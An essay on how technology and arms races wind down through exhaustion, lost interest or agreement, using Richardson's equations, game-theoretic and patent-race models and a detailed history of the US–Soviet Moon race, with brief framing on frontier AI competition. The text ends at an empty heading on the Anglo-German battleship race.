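# How Technology Races Wind Down: Exhaustion, Lost Interest and Agreement

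## What a technology race is and what counts as its ending

A technology race is a contest in which each rival speeds up work on a technology because the other is working on it. The rivals can be states or companies, and the technology can be a battleship, a moon rocket, an airliner or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Rivals expect that being first or ahead will bring them prestige, security, revenue, control or some mixture of these. Such races have been common in military and industrial history since the mid-nineteenth century. Most slowed down or stopped, and historians and theorists disagree about why. The disagreement has some practical importance now that governments and companies describe their work on AI as a race.

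Arms races are the best-studied kind of technology race. The political scientist Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, described one as a peacetime build-up in which two states or coalitions compete to increase their armaments out of "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Each side must set its own level by looking at the other. Huntington therefore excluded the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other fleet. Britain based its battleship numbers on its rivals' fleets but its cruiser numbers on the needs of its empire, so only its battleship building was part of a race. The distinction matters for endings because a country that builds up its arms for internal reasons has no particular reason to stop when a rival does.

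Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites a historian's warning that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no clear start or finish lines. (The Moon race was unusual in having a finish line.) We therefore have to judge whether a race has ended by what the rivals do. De-escalation is a lasting fall in the effort they put into a race, whether or not they announce it.

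A race can de-escalate in three ways. Exhaustion means that a rival de-escalates because it cannot pay, or will not give up other things to keep paying. A German government fell in 1909 when it could not get the taxes for three new battleships a year through parliament, and the naval race with Britain slackened a few years later. Lost interest means that the rivals de-escalate because they judge the prize to be worth less than before. France and Russia ended two decades of naval rivalry with Britain once the ententes of 1904 and 1907 had settled the colonial quarrels behind it. Agreement means that rivals de-escalate because each accepts limits on condition that the others do too. The United States, Britain and Japan capped their battle fleets together in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. George Downs and Daniel Moran recount all three cases in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* (2018).

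The ententes were agreements about colonies and did not limit ships. Naval building slowed because it no longer had a purpose. Other races ended by more than one route. Argentina and Chile armed against each other at sea from 1890, strained their budgets badly, and neglected public works to pay for European guns and ships. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that the burden was beyond the country's capacity, and that Chile must either use its armaments or cut them. The next year the two governments signed a pact that limited their navies and sent the remaining boundary disputes to arbitration. Exhaustion led them to negotiate, and the agreement ended the race. Huntington thought this works only when the cost weighs about equally on both sides, since a state that can afford to continue usually rejects the offer.

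A rival can also stop or slow without any promise from the other, which is called unilateral restraint. A race can also end in war. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editor added a table showing how the thirteen races on Huntington's list had turned out. Twelve were over by then. On average, the five that ended in war had lasted less than five years; the three that ended in arms control, about eleven; and the four that petered out, twenty. Twelve cases are too few to support much, and "petered out" doesn't distinguish rivals who ran short of money from rivals who stopped caring.

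### Signs that a race is slowing

Spending is the usual measure of a race, but it can be badly misleading. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. During those years Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete, and the race with Germany intensified. Huntington explains this by distinguishing races in quantity from races in quality. Rivals who build more of the same weapon divert money from civilian use, so their military budgets rise, while rivals who invent better weapons can replace the old ones within the same budget. Smith also notes that spending is only an input, and countries differ in how much capability they get for it.

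The pace of the work itself, measured by missile tests, rocket launches or keels laid, is harder to misread. Germany's plan from 1898 called for three capital ships a year for twenty years, and Britain announced eight in a single programme in 1909, so the race was obvious even without the accounts. But this measure lags, because large projects take years to build and deliveries can continue long after a government has lost the will to compete.

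The goal's rank in official plans tends to change earlier. In 1889 Britain formally adopted the rule that its navy should at least equal any two others combined, which made the goal's high rank public. After 1912 even Admiral Tirpitz, the architect of the German fleet, accepted a British lead of 16 to 10 in capital ships. Plans are also the easiest evidence to fake. Huntington thought most disarmament proposals were moves in the race, made by a side that hoped to fix a favourable ratio without paying for it. A fall in one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of de-escalation, but the evidence becomes strong if all of them fall and stay down for years.

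### Pauses, victories and displacement

De-escalation lasts longer than a pause. In 1899 Argentina and Chile agreed to restrict arms spending, but two years later their boundary dispute flared up and both were buying arms again. France and Britain suspended their naval race to fight as allies in the Crimean War, then resumed it. Governments of the period also proposed naval "holidays", fixed terms in which nobody would build. Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany one between 1912 and 1914, when Britain was ahead, and the Germans saw no benefit in it. In 1936 the United States readily accepted a six-year holiday in large cruisers, having already started building all those an earlier treaty allowed it. A pause of this sort requires little sacrifice from the leader and does not remove the causes of the race.

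Victory means being ahead, and it may or may not reduce anyone's effort. Victory was followed by de-escalation in the mid-1860s, when France gave up challenging Britain's three-to-two lead at sea and both naval budgets then barely moved for almost twenty years. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but its race with the Soviet Union sped up after that. Britain's success with the *Dreadnought* devalued its own large stock of older battleships and gave Germany a fresh start. Huntington compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. A victory in such a race does little to end it unless the loser stops competing.

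Displacement is the movement of a race from a limited or abandoned technology to another. After the Washington treaty capped battleships, Britain and the United States competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Germany paused its army buildup in the 1890s to build a navy against Britain, then returned to its army race with France when the naval race slowed in 1912. Anyone counting only battleships would have recorded two de-escalations, even though the effort had shifted to cruisers in the first case and to the army in the second.

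### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, began there to write the causes of war as equations. Smith gives the model in its standard form, where x and y are the arms of two countries and t is time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the upper line is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival. The country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k measures how strongly it responds. The term ax is fatigue. Arms cost money, the cost grows with the stock, and a measures how much that cost holds the country back. The last term, g, stands for whatever would push the country to arm even if neither side had any weapons, such as a grievance or a standing ambition. The lower line describes the rival in the same way, with l, b and h in place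 of k, a and g.

Suppose the two countries are identical and each has 100 units, with k = 0.3, a = 0.2 and g = 10. Reaction adds 30, fatigue removes 20 and ambition adds 10, so each side grows by 20 in the next period. At 120 units each they grow by 22, and at 142 by about 24. Growth speeds up because reaction is stronger than fatigue. We can now change one term at a time, for both countries together.

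| Change | Sum at x = y = 100 | Growth per period | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 20 + 10 | +20 | Grows ever faster |
| Exhaustion: a rises to 0.5 | 30 − 50 + 10 | −10 | Settles at 50 |
| Lost interest: g falls to −15 | 30 − 20 − 15 | −5 | Falls to zero |
| Agreement: k falls to 0.1 | 10 − 20 + 10 | 0 | Stays at 100 |

The last column follows from the same arithmetic and shows that the routes differ in their effects as well as their causes. Exhaustion shrinks the arsenals only until the rivals can afford them again. Agreement at this strength only freezes them. If x counts warships, a freeze is a real fall in effort, because the yards build only replacements, but if x is annual spending, the rivals have merely stopped raising it. A tighter agreement that cut k to zero would give −10.

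Lost interest ends the race only if g turns negative, as though the rivals wanted to be rid of the contest, and does so in time. Lowering g from 10 to 0 is not enough, because both arsenals would still grow by 10 a period out of mutual fear. With g at −15, the arsenals decline from any level below 150 but keep growing from any level above it, because each side still reacts to the other as strongly as before, and that reaction can shrink arsenals as well as enlarge them.

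Putting agreement into k is an interpretation. Richardson's own short account, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), describes g as feelings "about the treaty-situation", which could be positive or negative. On that reading, a settlement that removes a grievance, as the ententes did, lowers g, while a treaty that limits ships and lets each side relax about the other's plans lowers k. The meaning of a is no more certain. Smith points out that it could stand for fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country approaches a level it wanted all along, without changing the equation.

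The model has not described data well. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth as support, but two countries that each expand for internal reasons would produce the same curve. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the whole action–reaction scheme highly dubious because studies of individual weapons kept finding domestic motives behind them. Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case because their military spending tracked each other's from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. The equations are useful for telling the three routes apart but not for forecasting.

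### Rivals that choose

The model's main flaw is that nobody in it decides anything. Each country's growth follows mechanically from the two stocks. Richardson himself wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government in the model cannot foresee where the race is heading, make a promise, bluff, or wonder whether the other side will cheat. The model can represent agreement only as an outside change to k, and it does not explain why either rival would consent.

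Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, models the decisions that Richardson's equations leave out. It usually starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each choose whether to arm or hold back. If they play only once, each does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm, although both would be better off if neither had. If they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, restraint can hold because cheating brings later retaliation. This gives states a motive for agreement that is missing from Richardson's equations. Downs and Moran caution that history suggests different races follow different patterns of incentives, and that there is little reason to think every race is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

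*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) also criticises these games, because in the prisoner's dilemma weapons never accumulate and states cannot use them. Later models by other theorists let states attack, but had them choose their forces afresh each year or arm only once. In Fearon's model, two states decide in every period whether to build one more unit and then whether to attack. Units last once built, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. In equilibrium, both states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. Each then has a number of units equal to the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, each side stops at two units, because a third would give it an advantage of only three to two. If a ten per cent advantage is enough, each stops at eleven.

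So a race can level off without either side running out of money or signing a treaty, because the next weapon is no longer worth its price. This is close to lost interest, although the states care about their security as much as ever. The stopping point also depends on how much each side can see of what the other is doing, and therefore on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping to a limit. The further a rival could get before anyone noticed, the more arms both sides need before they feel safe. In Fearon's model, if building up to a stable level would cost too much, the states fight at the outset.

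### Who is racing in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to avoid "arms race" for the competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses far beyond weapons. "Technology race" is one of the terms they use instead. The race takes place between companies and between countries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for commercial leadership. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models them as rivals that each choose how much computing power to put into faster research, while all of them share the risk of a catastrophe. The United States and China compete for security and control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*,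 counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68, so many firms are competing but two countries produce most of the models. It is less certain that the two countries are yet in a race in the full sense. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States is partly responding to a rival that has a different goal, or is pursuing the same goal more slowly than Washington believes.

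## How the Moon race ended, 1961 to 1975

The United States has raced against a rival with a different goal before. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon, but the Soviet government did not approve its own landing programme until August 1964, so for three years only the United States was trying to land. Both countries then competed until Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, or until May 1974 if we count the Soviet Union's continued work on a Moon rocket after it had lost. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

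Exhaustion, lost interest and agreement all fit a loose account of how the Moon race ended, but they predict different orders of events. If exhaustion ended the race, effort should have fallen when the costs became too heavy, whoever was ahead. If lost interest ended it, effort should have fallen after something made a landing less valuable. If an agreement ended it, the agreement should have come before effort fell.

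### Kennedy's commitment

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, in October 1957. According to the historian John Logsdon's essay *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, President Eisenhower thought it unwise to compete in space mainly for prestige and refused to fund a crash programme. Kennedy reversed the policy after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit on 12 April 1961. Eight days later he asked Vice President Johnson whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and warned of very heavy costs for many years. NASA's budget rose by 89 per cent at once and by another 101 per cent the next year.

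"I'm not that interested in space," Kennedy privately told his advisers in November 1962, in a taped meeting that *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (Logsdon, 2019) quotes. He complained that the spending was wrecking the budget, and said that the only justification for going so fast was the hope of beating the Soviets after starting behind them. A government review a year later ranked "demonstrating an important space achievement ahead of the USSR" first among Apollo's purposes, followed by technology with possible uses in defence, and then science.

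The Moon race had an indirect military purpose. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, called the rockets "a surrogate for military power", because other countries would judge American strength by them. The prize was therefore mainly prestige, and most of it would go to whichever country reached the Moon first. Such a prize should lose much of its value to both rivals once one of them wins it.

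### The offers of a joint landing

Kennedy would have preferred to share the project. On 3 and 4 June 1961, less than two weeks after his speech to Congress, he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna and proposed going to the Moon together. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate*, Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later said that the United States had little to bargain with in 1961 because the Soviet Union was so far ahead. The two countries did agree in 1962 to exchange some scientific data, including satellite weather observations.

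By the summer of 1963 Kennedy had more to offer the Soviets and more reason to cooperate with them. The Soviet Union had backed down over Cuba and was about to sign a treaty banning most nuclear tests. At home, Eisenhower was calling the Moon race "nuts" and Congress was preparing to cut NASA's budget. There were also hints that the Soviets were not racing. Bernard Lovell, the British astronomer who ran the Jodrell Bank radio telescope, toured Soviet observatories that summer and talked to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Keldysh told him that Soviet scientists saw no immediate way to protect cosmonauts from solar outbursts and no economical way to launch enough material for a safe return. He added that unmanned craft could do the science sooner and for less money. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of its later joint flight with the Soviets, gives the full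 exchange.

Reporters asked Kennedy on 17 July 1963 whether the United States would carry on if the Soviets dropped out. He said it should, because a landing would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space". He was less sure in private. In a meeting on 18 September, taped and later released by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2011), he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that space had "lost a lot of its glamour", and that the programme looked like "a hell of a lot of dough" when scientists could learn most of what they wanted to know from instruments. Kennedy thought that a tremendous Soviet feat would revive interest. Without one, he expected to need a military justification to defend Apollo through the 1964 election.

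Two days later, at the United Nations, he asked why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed that the two countries explore a joint expedition. Aviation Week's *Kennedy's Offer Stirs Confusion, Dismay* reported that most observers took this to mean either that the United States would miss its deadline or that it no longer wanted to pay. The historian Giles Alston argued in 1989 that worry about support in Congress had little to do with the offer, since Kennedy made it without considering how Congress would react. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* sets out that argument, but the tape has since weakened it by showing that Kennedy was worried about Congress that week. In the released excerpts, though, he proposes to solve the problem by giving Apollo a military purpose and doesn't mention sharing it. Webb remembered Kennedy also telling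 him that morning that he wanted to cooperate as part of a wider effort to improve relations, so cost was probably one of several motives.

A joint programme might well have slowed the race. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote to him on the day of the meeting with Webb, "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off." But cooperation might not have saved money. Alton Frye, a RAND Corporation analyst who studied the offer that winter, thought combining American and Soviet hardware would delay a landing well into the 1970s and cost more in the end.

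Kennedy's proposal for a joint landing immediately weakened Apollo at home. He had asked for $5.7 billion for NASA, and a House subcommittee came within one vote of giving him $4.2 billion. NASA eventually got $5.2 billion. In December Congress also barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent, and repeated the ban in later budgets.

The Soviet reply was confused. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called Kennedy's speech "very good" and "conciliatory", as Merriman Smith of UPI reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (1963), but the Soviet press virtually ignored it. On 26 October Khrushchev said that no cosmonaut flights to the Moon were planned and wished the Americans success, as retold in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon*. Within two weeks he denied that he had given up. His son Sergei later claimed that Khrushchev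 had decided in early November to accept Kennedy's offer after all, as Sietzen reported in *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (1997). Most of what historians know about Khrushchev's private reaction comes from Sergei, so this claim could easily be wrong. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which essentially ran the Soviet space programme, opposed any such cooperation.

The Soviet Union also had no approved landing programme in September 1963. Its engineers were still studying the idea, according to The Space Review. Khrushchev therefore had no landing programme to give up in return for Kennedy's offer to merge Apollo with a Soviet effort. He could have gained a share of the prestige while giving up little, but Congress would have had good reason to ask what the United States was getting.

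Kennedy persisted, and on 12 November he issued *NSAM 271, Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1963), a national security order that made Webb responsible for planning cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings. Kennedy died ten days later, and NASA sent its answer to President Johnson on 31 January 1964. NASA's planners did not know whether the Soviets had a landing programme but assumed they did. They also noted a suggestion that American pressure to cooperate might lead Moscow to start one if it had none.

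They therefore proposed to build trust in stages. The Soviets would first deliver what they already owed under the 1962 agreement. The two sides would next exchange data from past crewed flights, and the United States could check some of that data against independent sources. They would then share outlines of their landing plans, and finally enough detail to find duplicated work that one side could drop. The United States would not depend on Soviet performance at any stage.

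Webb told Johnson in NASA's letter of 30 April 1964 that the Soviet Union had not responded to the UN offer. The two governments never carried out the proposals in Webb's *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs* (1964). According to the editors who later reprinted it, this was because the Soviet Union decided that year to attempt its own Moon landing.

### The Soviet Union joins the race

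American launches seem to have prompted the Soviet decision to attempt a Moon landing. In January 1964 NASA launched a Saturn I rocket that could lift more than any Soviet one, and in May another Saturn I put a mock-up of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet designer, then lobbied for a landing. He met Khrushchev on 17 July and estimated the cost at about $4 billion, and the government approved the project on 3 August. The historian Asif Siddiqi, who gave this account to The Space Review, adds that for several years the Soviets had not believed the Americans were serious. Some histories date Soviet backing to 1963, perhaps because Korolev ordered his engineers to plan a landing that summer.

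From August 1964 each side was speeding up because of the other. But the Soviet side was badly short of money and was also trying to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. The same organisations built the missiles and the Moon rocket, and Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes how the rocket forces favoured weapons when they divided the funds. Marshal Malinovsky, the defence minister, told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not carry them out. The designers were also feuding. Valentin Glushko, who made the best Soviet engines, fell out with Korolev over fuel. In 1967 Glushko and another designer won approval for a competing Moon rocket, which used up resources before the government cancelled it.

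Korolev's rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage because each produced only about 150 tons of thrust, compared with about 690 for each first-stage engine of the American Saturn V. Getting 30 engines to fire together was the hardest part of the design. To save money and time, the designers did not build a ground stand for testing the whole stage. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage finished burning.

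Lack of money was a major reason the Soviet Union lost the race, but it did not make the Soviets stop. The military objected to the cost from the start, yet the work continued for almost ten years.

### Why spending peaked in 1966

American spending was falling well before the first Moon landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the peak of Apollo spending in 1966. The program cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) shows that totals closer to $20 billion leave out facilities, salaries and overheads. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at a little over 4 per cent, and Logsdon writes that it soon fell to a quarter of that under President Nixon.

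Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the landing. In 1966 *Newsweek* blamed the Vietnam War and the desperate state of American cities for dragging the space programme down, but the peak is not good evidence of exhaustion by itself. A large engineering project usually costs most while engineers are developing and testing the hardware, and less once they are flying it. Spending on Apollo's rockets and spacecraft, its two largest items, followed that pattern.

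Webb had also predicted the fall. In September 1963 he told Kennedy that spending would drop once NASA had enough support in 1964 and 1965 to "get over the hump". He also said that the cuts Congress was considering would delay the work by at least a year. A one-year delay would move the planned peak from 1964 and 1965 to about 1966.

So the peak in Apollo's own spending is weak evidence of exhaustion, and NASA's total budget is better evidence. A lunar base or a flight to Mars would have needed years of development, so if the government had meant to keep racing after the landing, it would have started moving money to a successor as Apollo's costs fell. Instead, NASA's total budget fell steeply from its peak in the mid-1960s. Apollo got the money it needed to finish, but the government funded no successor of similar size. It was already paying for a war and a campaign against poverty, and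 it would not give up other things to prepare for a second race. That unwillingness was a mild form of exhaustion, and it did not stop the first race.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. It prohibits states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also forbids military bases, weapons tests, military manoeuvres and territorial claims on the Moon. It does not limit rockets, crewed flights, spending, long-range missiles or spy satellites.

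In his 1963 speech to the UN, Kennedy noted that its members had already renounced territorial claims in space, and he accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft. The treaty made these commitments binding. Landing first would not bring a base or a territorial claim, which further weakened the military justification Kennedy had wanted in 1963. Large rockets still demonstrated military power, but a landing now offered little beyond prestige and know-how.

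The treaty resembles the ententes of 1904 and 1907 in this respect, but the Moon race sped up after the treaty, whereas naval building slowed after the ententes. Apollo's spending had peaked before January 1967, and the most intense part of the contest came in the next two and a half years. The treaty may have made it easier for both governments to lose interest later, but I can find no turning point in the race that resulted from it.

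### The landing and the American loss of interest

The race was closest in late 1968. Two unmanned Soviet craft, Zond-5 and Zond-6, flew around the Moon in September and November, but both suffered serious failures on the way home. The Soviets therefore cancelled a flight around the Moon with two cosmonauts in early December, and Apollo 8 took three Americans into lunar orbit that Christmas. On 3 July 1969, with Apollo 11 already on its launch pad, the second Soviet N1 Moon rocket fell back moments after lift-off and destroyed its pad. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July.

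The American effort to send people to the Moon then wound down quickly. By the end of 1970 the White House had cancelled the last three planned landings. NASA proposed to build a large space station and to send an expedition to Mars in the 1980s, but Nixon rejected the plan. He wrote that space spending must take its place within "a rigorous system of national priorities". The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. In its next budget proposal, NASA requested no more money for Apollo, saying the program had achieved its objectives.

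Nixon's wording fits both exhaustion and lost interest, but the costs suggest lost interest. NASA had already paid for most of the development by 1970, and much of the remaining hardware, including Saturn V rockets, ended up in museums. Each extra landing would have cost much less than the first. If the government would no longer pay this lower price, it probably valued the landings less than before, unless other demands on the budget had grown enormously.

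However, the presidency had also changed. Nixon took office exactly six months before the landing, and Seattle Astronomy (2015) quotes Logsdon as saying that Nixon treated space as domestic politics, where Kennedy had treated it as foreign policy. A president who cared more about prestige abroad might have continued, but it is hard to see why, since the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and Kennedy had given no other reason for going so fast.

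For nearly all of the 1960s, most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the money, so the public did not lose interest in it. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collected polls from throughout the decade, in which 45 to 60 per cent of Americans consistently said that the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16 per cent wanted to increase it. Over the next three and a half years, those figures moved to 40 and 14 per cent. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once, in July 1969, when 53 per cent did during the landing.

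The White House and Congress built Apollo through eight years of public doubt, then changed their minds and wound it down just after public approval peaked. These polls are evidence against the popular story that an excited public got bored and politicians followed. Launius notes that answers to questions about spending depend heavily on the wording, but the polls would have to be far off to have missed widespread enthusiasm.

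### The end of the Soviet rocket

After Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the Soviet Union launched the N1 twice more, in 1971 and in November 1972, which suggests that being first was not its only goal. It continued partly because its engineers had found another use for the rocket. By 1974 they were planning to build a lunar base with several N1 launches over four or five years. Ministries and factories had also put a decade of work into the rocket.

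In early May 1974 Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary for the defence industry, called a meeting to decide the future of the N1 rocket. He did not invite its chief designer, Vasily Mishin, or the head of the bureau that made its engines. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*, the leadership no longer believed that anyone could make 30 of its engines work together reliably. Keldysh admitted that there were no scientific projects to justify the N1 and said the Moon was no longer a priority for scientists. Even the ministers whose factories were building the rocket supported stopping work on it. Yuri Mozhorin, the director of a rocket research institute, reportedly argued for one more test with new engines, but could not guarantee its success.

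A decree of 21 May replaced Mishin with Glushko, Korolev's old rival, who ordered all work on the N1 to stop on 5 June. Officers at the launch site took a risk by writing a letter of protest to the party, but their only punishment was a lecture.

There is some evidence for exhaustion. Glushko mentioned the need to save resources in his order, and the project had cost an estimated four billion roubles. But engineers were already preparing the next N1 for launch, and one more test would have cost little compared with the programme that replaced it. Engine failure was clearly a reason to stop, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. A prize may be worth less because the technology for reaching it doesn't work, or the technology may need more money than the government will spend.

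Keldysh's admission is more revealing when compared with his remark to Lovell in 1963 that unmanned craft could do the science more cheaply. He disowned Lovell's report that October, but the scientific case for sending people had apparently been weak all along, and the Soviet government still approved a landing in 1964. The Soviet Union had built its rocket because of the rivalry with the Americans, which was over by 1974. The Americans had won, stopped flying to the Moon and stopped making the Saturn V.

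The Soviet leadership remained interested in the rivalry itself. Keldysh argued at the May meeting that any flight to Mars would first require a reusable launcher and a large orbital station, a view close to American thinking at the time. NASA was by then developing the Space Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane, and Moscow increasingly saw it as a military threat. Glushko wanted to develop new rockets and build a lunar base, but the government directed him to match the Shuttle. The result was Buran, a Soviet spaceplane that made its only orbital flight, uncrewed, in November 1988.

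When the Moon race ended, the competition in space shifted to another project rather than easing overall. The Soviet Union had entered the race after seeing an American capsule in orbit, left after the Americans had left, and followed them to the next project. Its government was still reacting to the United States almost as strongly as before.

### Cooperation and its lapse

The agreement that people associate with the end of the Moon race came late, on 24 May 1972, when Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed it in Moscow. According to NASA, one of its articles called for a joint docking system so that the two countries' spacecraft could link up in orbit. The same summit produced the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences, but the space agreement did not limit landings or rockets.

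The May 1972 agreement to fly a joint mission was not the main cause of the race's end. The United States had cancelled its last three planned landings by the end of 1970, and the Soviet Union launched its fourth N1 Moon rocket six months after the signing. The agreement was more likely a result of the race winding down. Once neither side expected to gain much by being first, they could share a flight without giving up anything they valued. Kennedy had justified the Moon programme by the need to be first, but Nixon told a visiting Soviet academician, "It doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results," in a conversation quoted in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021).

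The joint flight, the Apollo-Soyuz Test Project, took place in July 1975. The last Apollo spacecraft to fly docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews later toured both countries together. Plans for a second flight were in trouble before the first one took off, and it never happened. In May 1974, the month Ustinov stopped the N1, the deputy national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, reported that the Soviets were moving very slowly on the idea, possibly because Keldysh was seriously ill. The Soviets had ruled out a visit to their Salyut space station, and NASA doubted that another flight with only Apollo and Soyuz was worthwhile.

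Cooperation in space suffered after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although scientists kept up some exchanges. The National Security Archive is too generous in describing this cooperation as seemingly untouched by the worsening relations of the late 1970s and 1980s. The United States let the 1972 agreement expire in 1982, in protest at martial law in Poland, and the two governments did not sign another until 1987. Neither government went back to building a Moon lander after the agreement expired, which suggests that the agreement had not been holding them back.

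## The case that races end when the money runs out

The battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is better evidence for exhaustion than the Moon race. Germany planned its fleet around a budget, Britain drove up the price of battleships, and from 1912 Germany built far fewer of them. The Soviet Union stopped competing in the Moon race for reasons other than lack of money.

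People who hold the exhaustion view argue that a rival will add another ship or rocket as long as it can raise the money and has no better use for it. Each step tends to cost more than the last, because each side has to improve on what the other has just built, while tax revenue usually grows slowly. Eventually one rival refuses to take the next step, even though it wants the prize as much as ever and nobody has promised it anything. Winston Churchill, who became the minister in charge of the British navy in October 1911, based his policy on this idea. In a letter quoted by Maurer (2014), he told a newspaper editor that steady British building would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war".

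A competitor may stop spending because it is unable to pay or because it is unwilling to. A company can run out of money because lenders and investors can refuse it, which is the usual worry about spending on AI. A government rarely runs out in that sense, since it can tax or borrow more if it accepts the political consequences. How a government uses its money afterwards helps show why it stopped. If it cuts everything else along with battleships, it probably could not pay, but if it raises a new tax for soldiers, it probably could have paid for the battleships and chose not to.

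### Why a rival that falls behind gives up

A rival that is behind may also stop because extra effort is unlikely to win it anything. Economists worked this out in the 1980s for companies racing for a patent. In the main model in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) reached a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

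A simpler race from *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) helps show why. The first player to reach 16 points wins a prize of 20, and players who tie share it. In each round, a player can buy nothing, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both players buy points, each also gets a free point because each learns from the other's work.

Suppose both sides start at zero. Neither is willing to risk letting the other get ahead, so each buys two points a round and receives a third free. They finish together after six rounds. Each has spent 4.8 and collects 10, which leaves a profit of 5.2.

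If one player starts two points ahead, the follower buys nothing, and the leader buys one point a round for 14 rounds, spending 2.8 and keeping 17.2. The follower could afford to compete, but if it bought two points every round, the leader could do the same and still finish two points ahead, so the follower's spending would gain it nothing. A gap of two points in 16 cuts the players' combined spending from 9.6 to 2.8 and makes the race last more than twice as long.

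The leader also has more to lose from a tie than the follower has to gain. If the follower could immediately draw level at two points each, both would sprint for five rounds and each would make a profit of 6. Catching up is therefore worth 6 to the follower, but being caught would reduce the leader's profit by 11.2.

Drew Fudenberg and three other economists showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a follower should stay in a patent race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite to win. A new technology can give it that hope by making the leader's earlier work obsolete.

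Real followers are slower to give up than the theory predicts. Kassab and Xie had 94 people run 470 of these races in a laboratory. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 when the players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Effort followed the predicted order, but many followers kept putting effort into races they were very likely to lose. The economist Daniel Zizzo had tested the 1987 model itself in 2002 and found less support for it, because leaders in his experiment did not invest more than followers.

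Even if the follower does quit, the leader may carry on. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) presents an earlier model in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In those cases, the loser's departure doesn't change the winner's effort. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go.

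### The battleship race, 1906 to 1914

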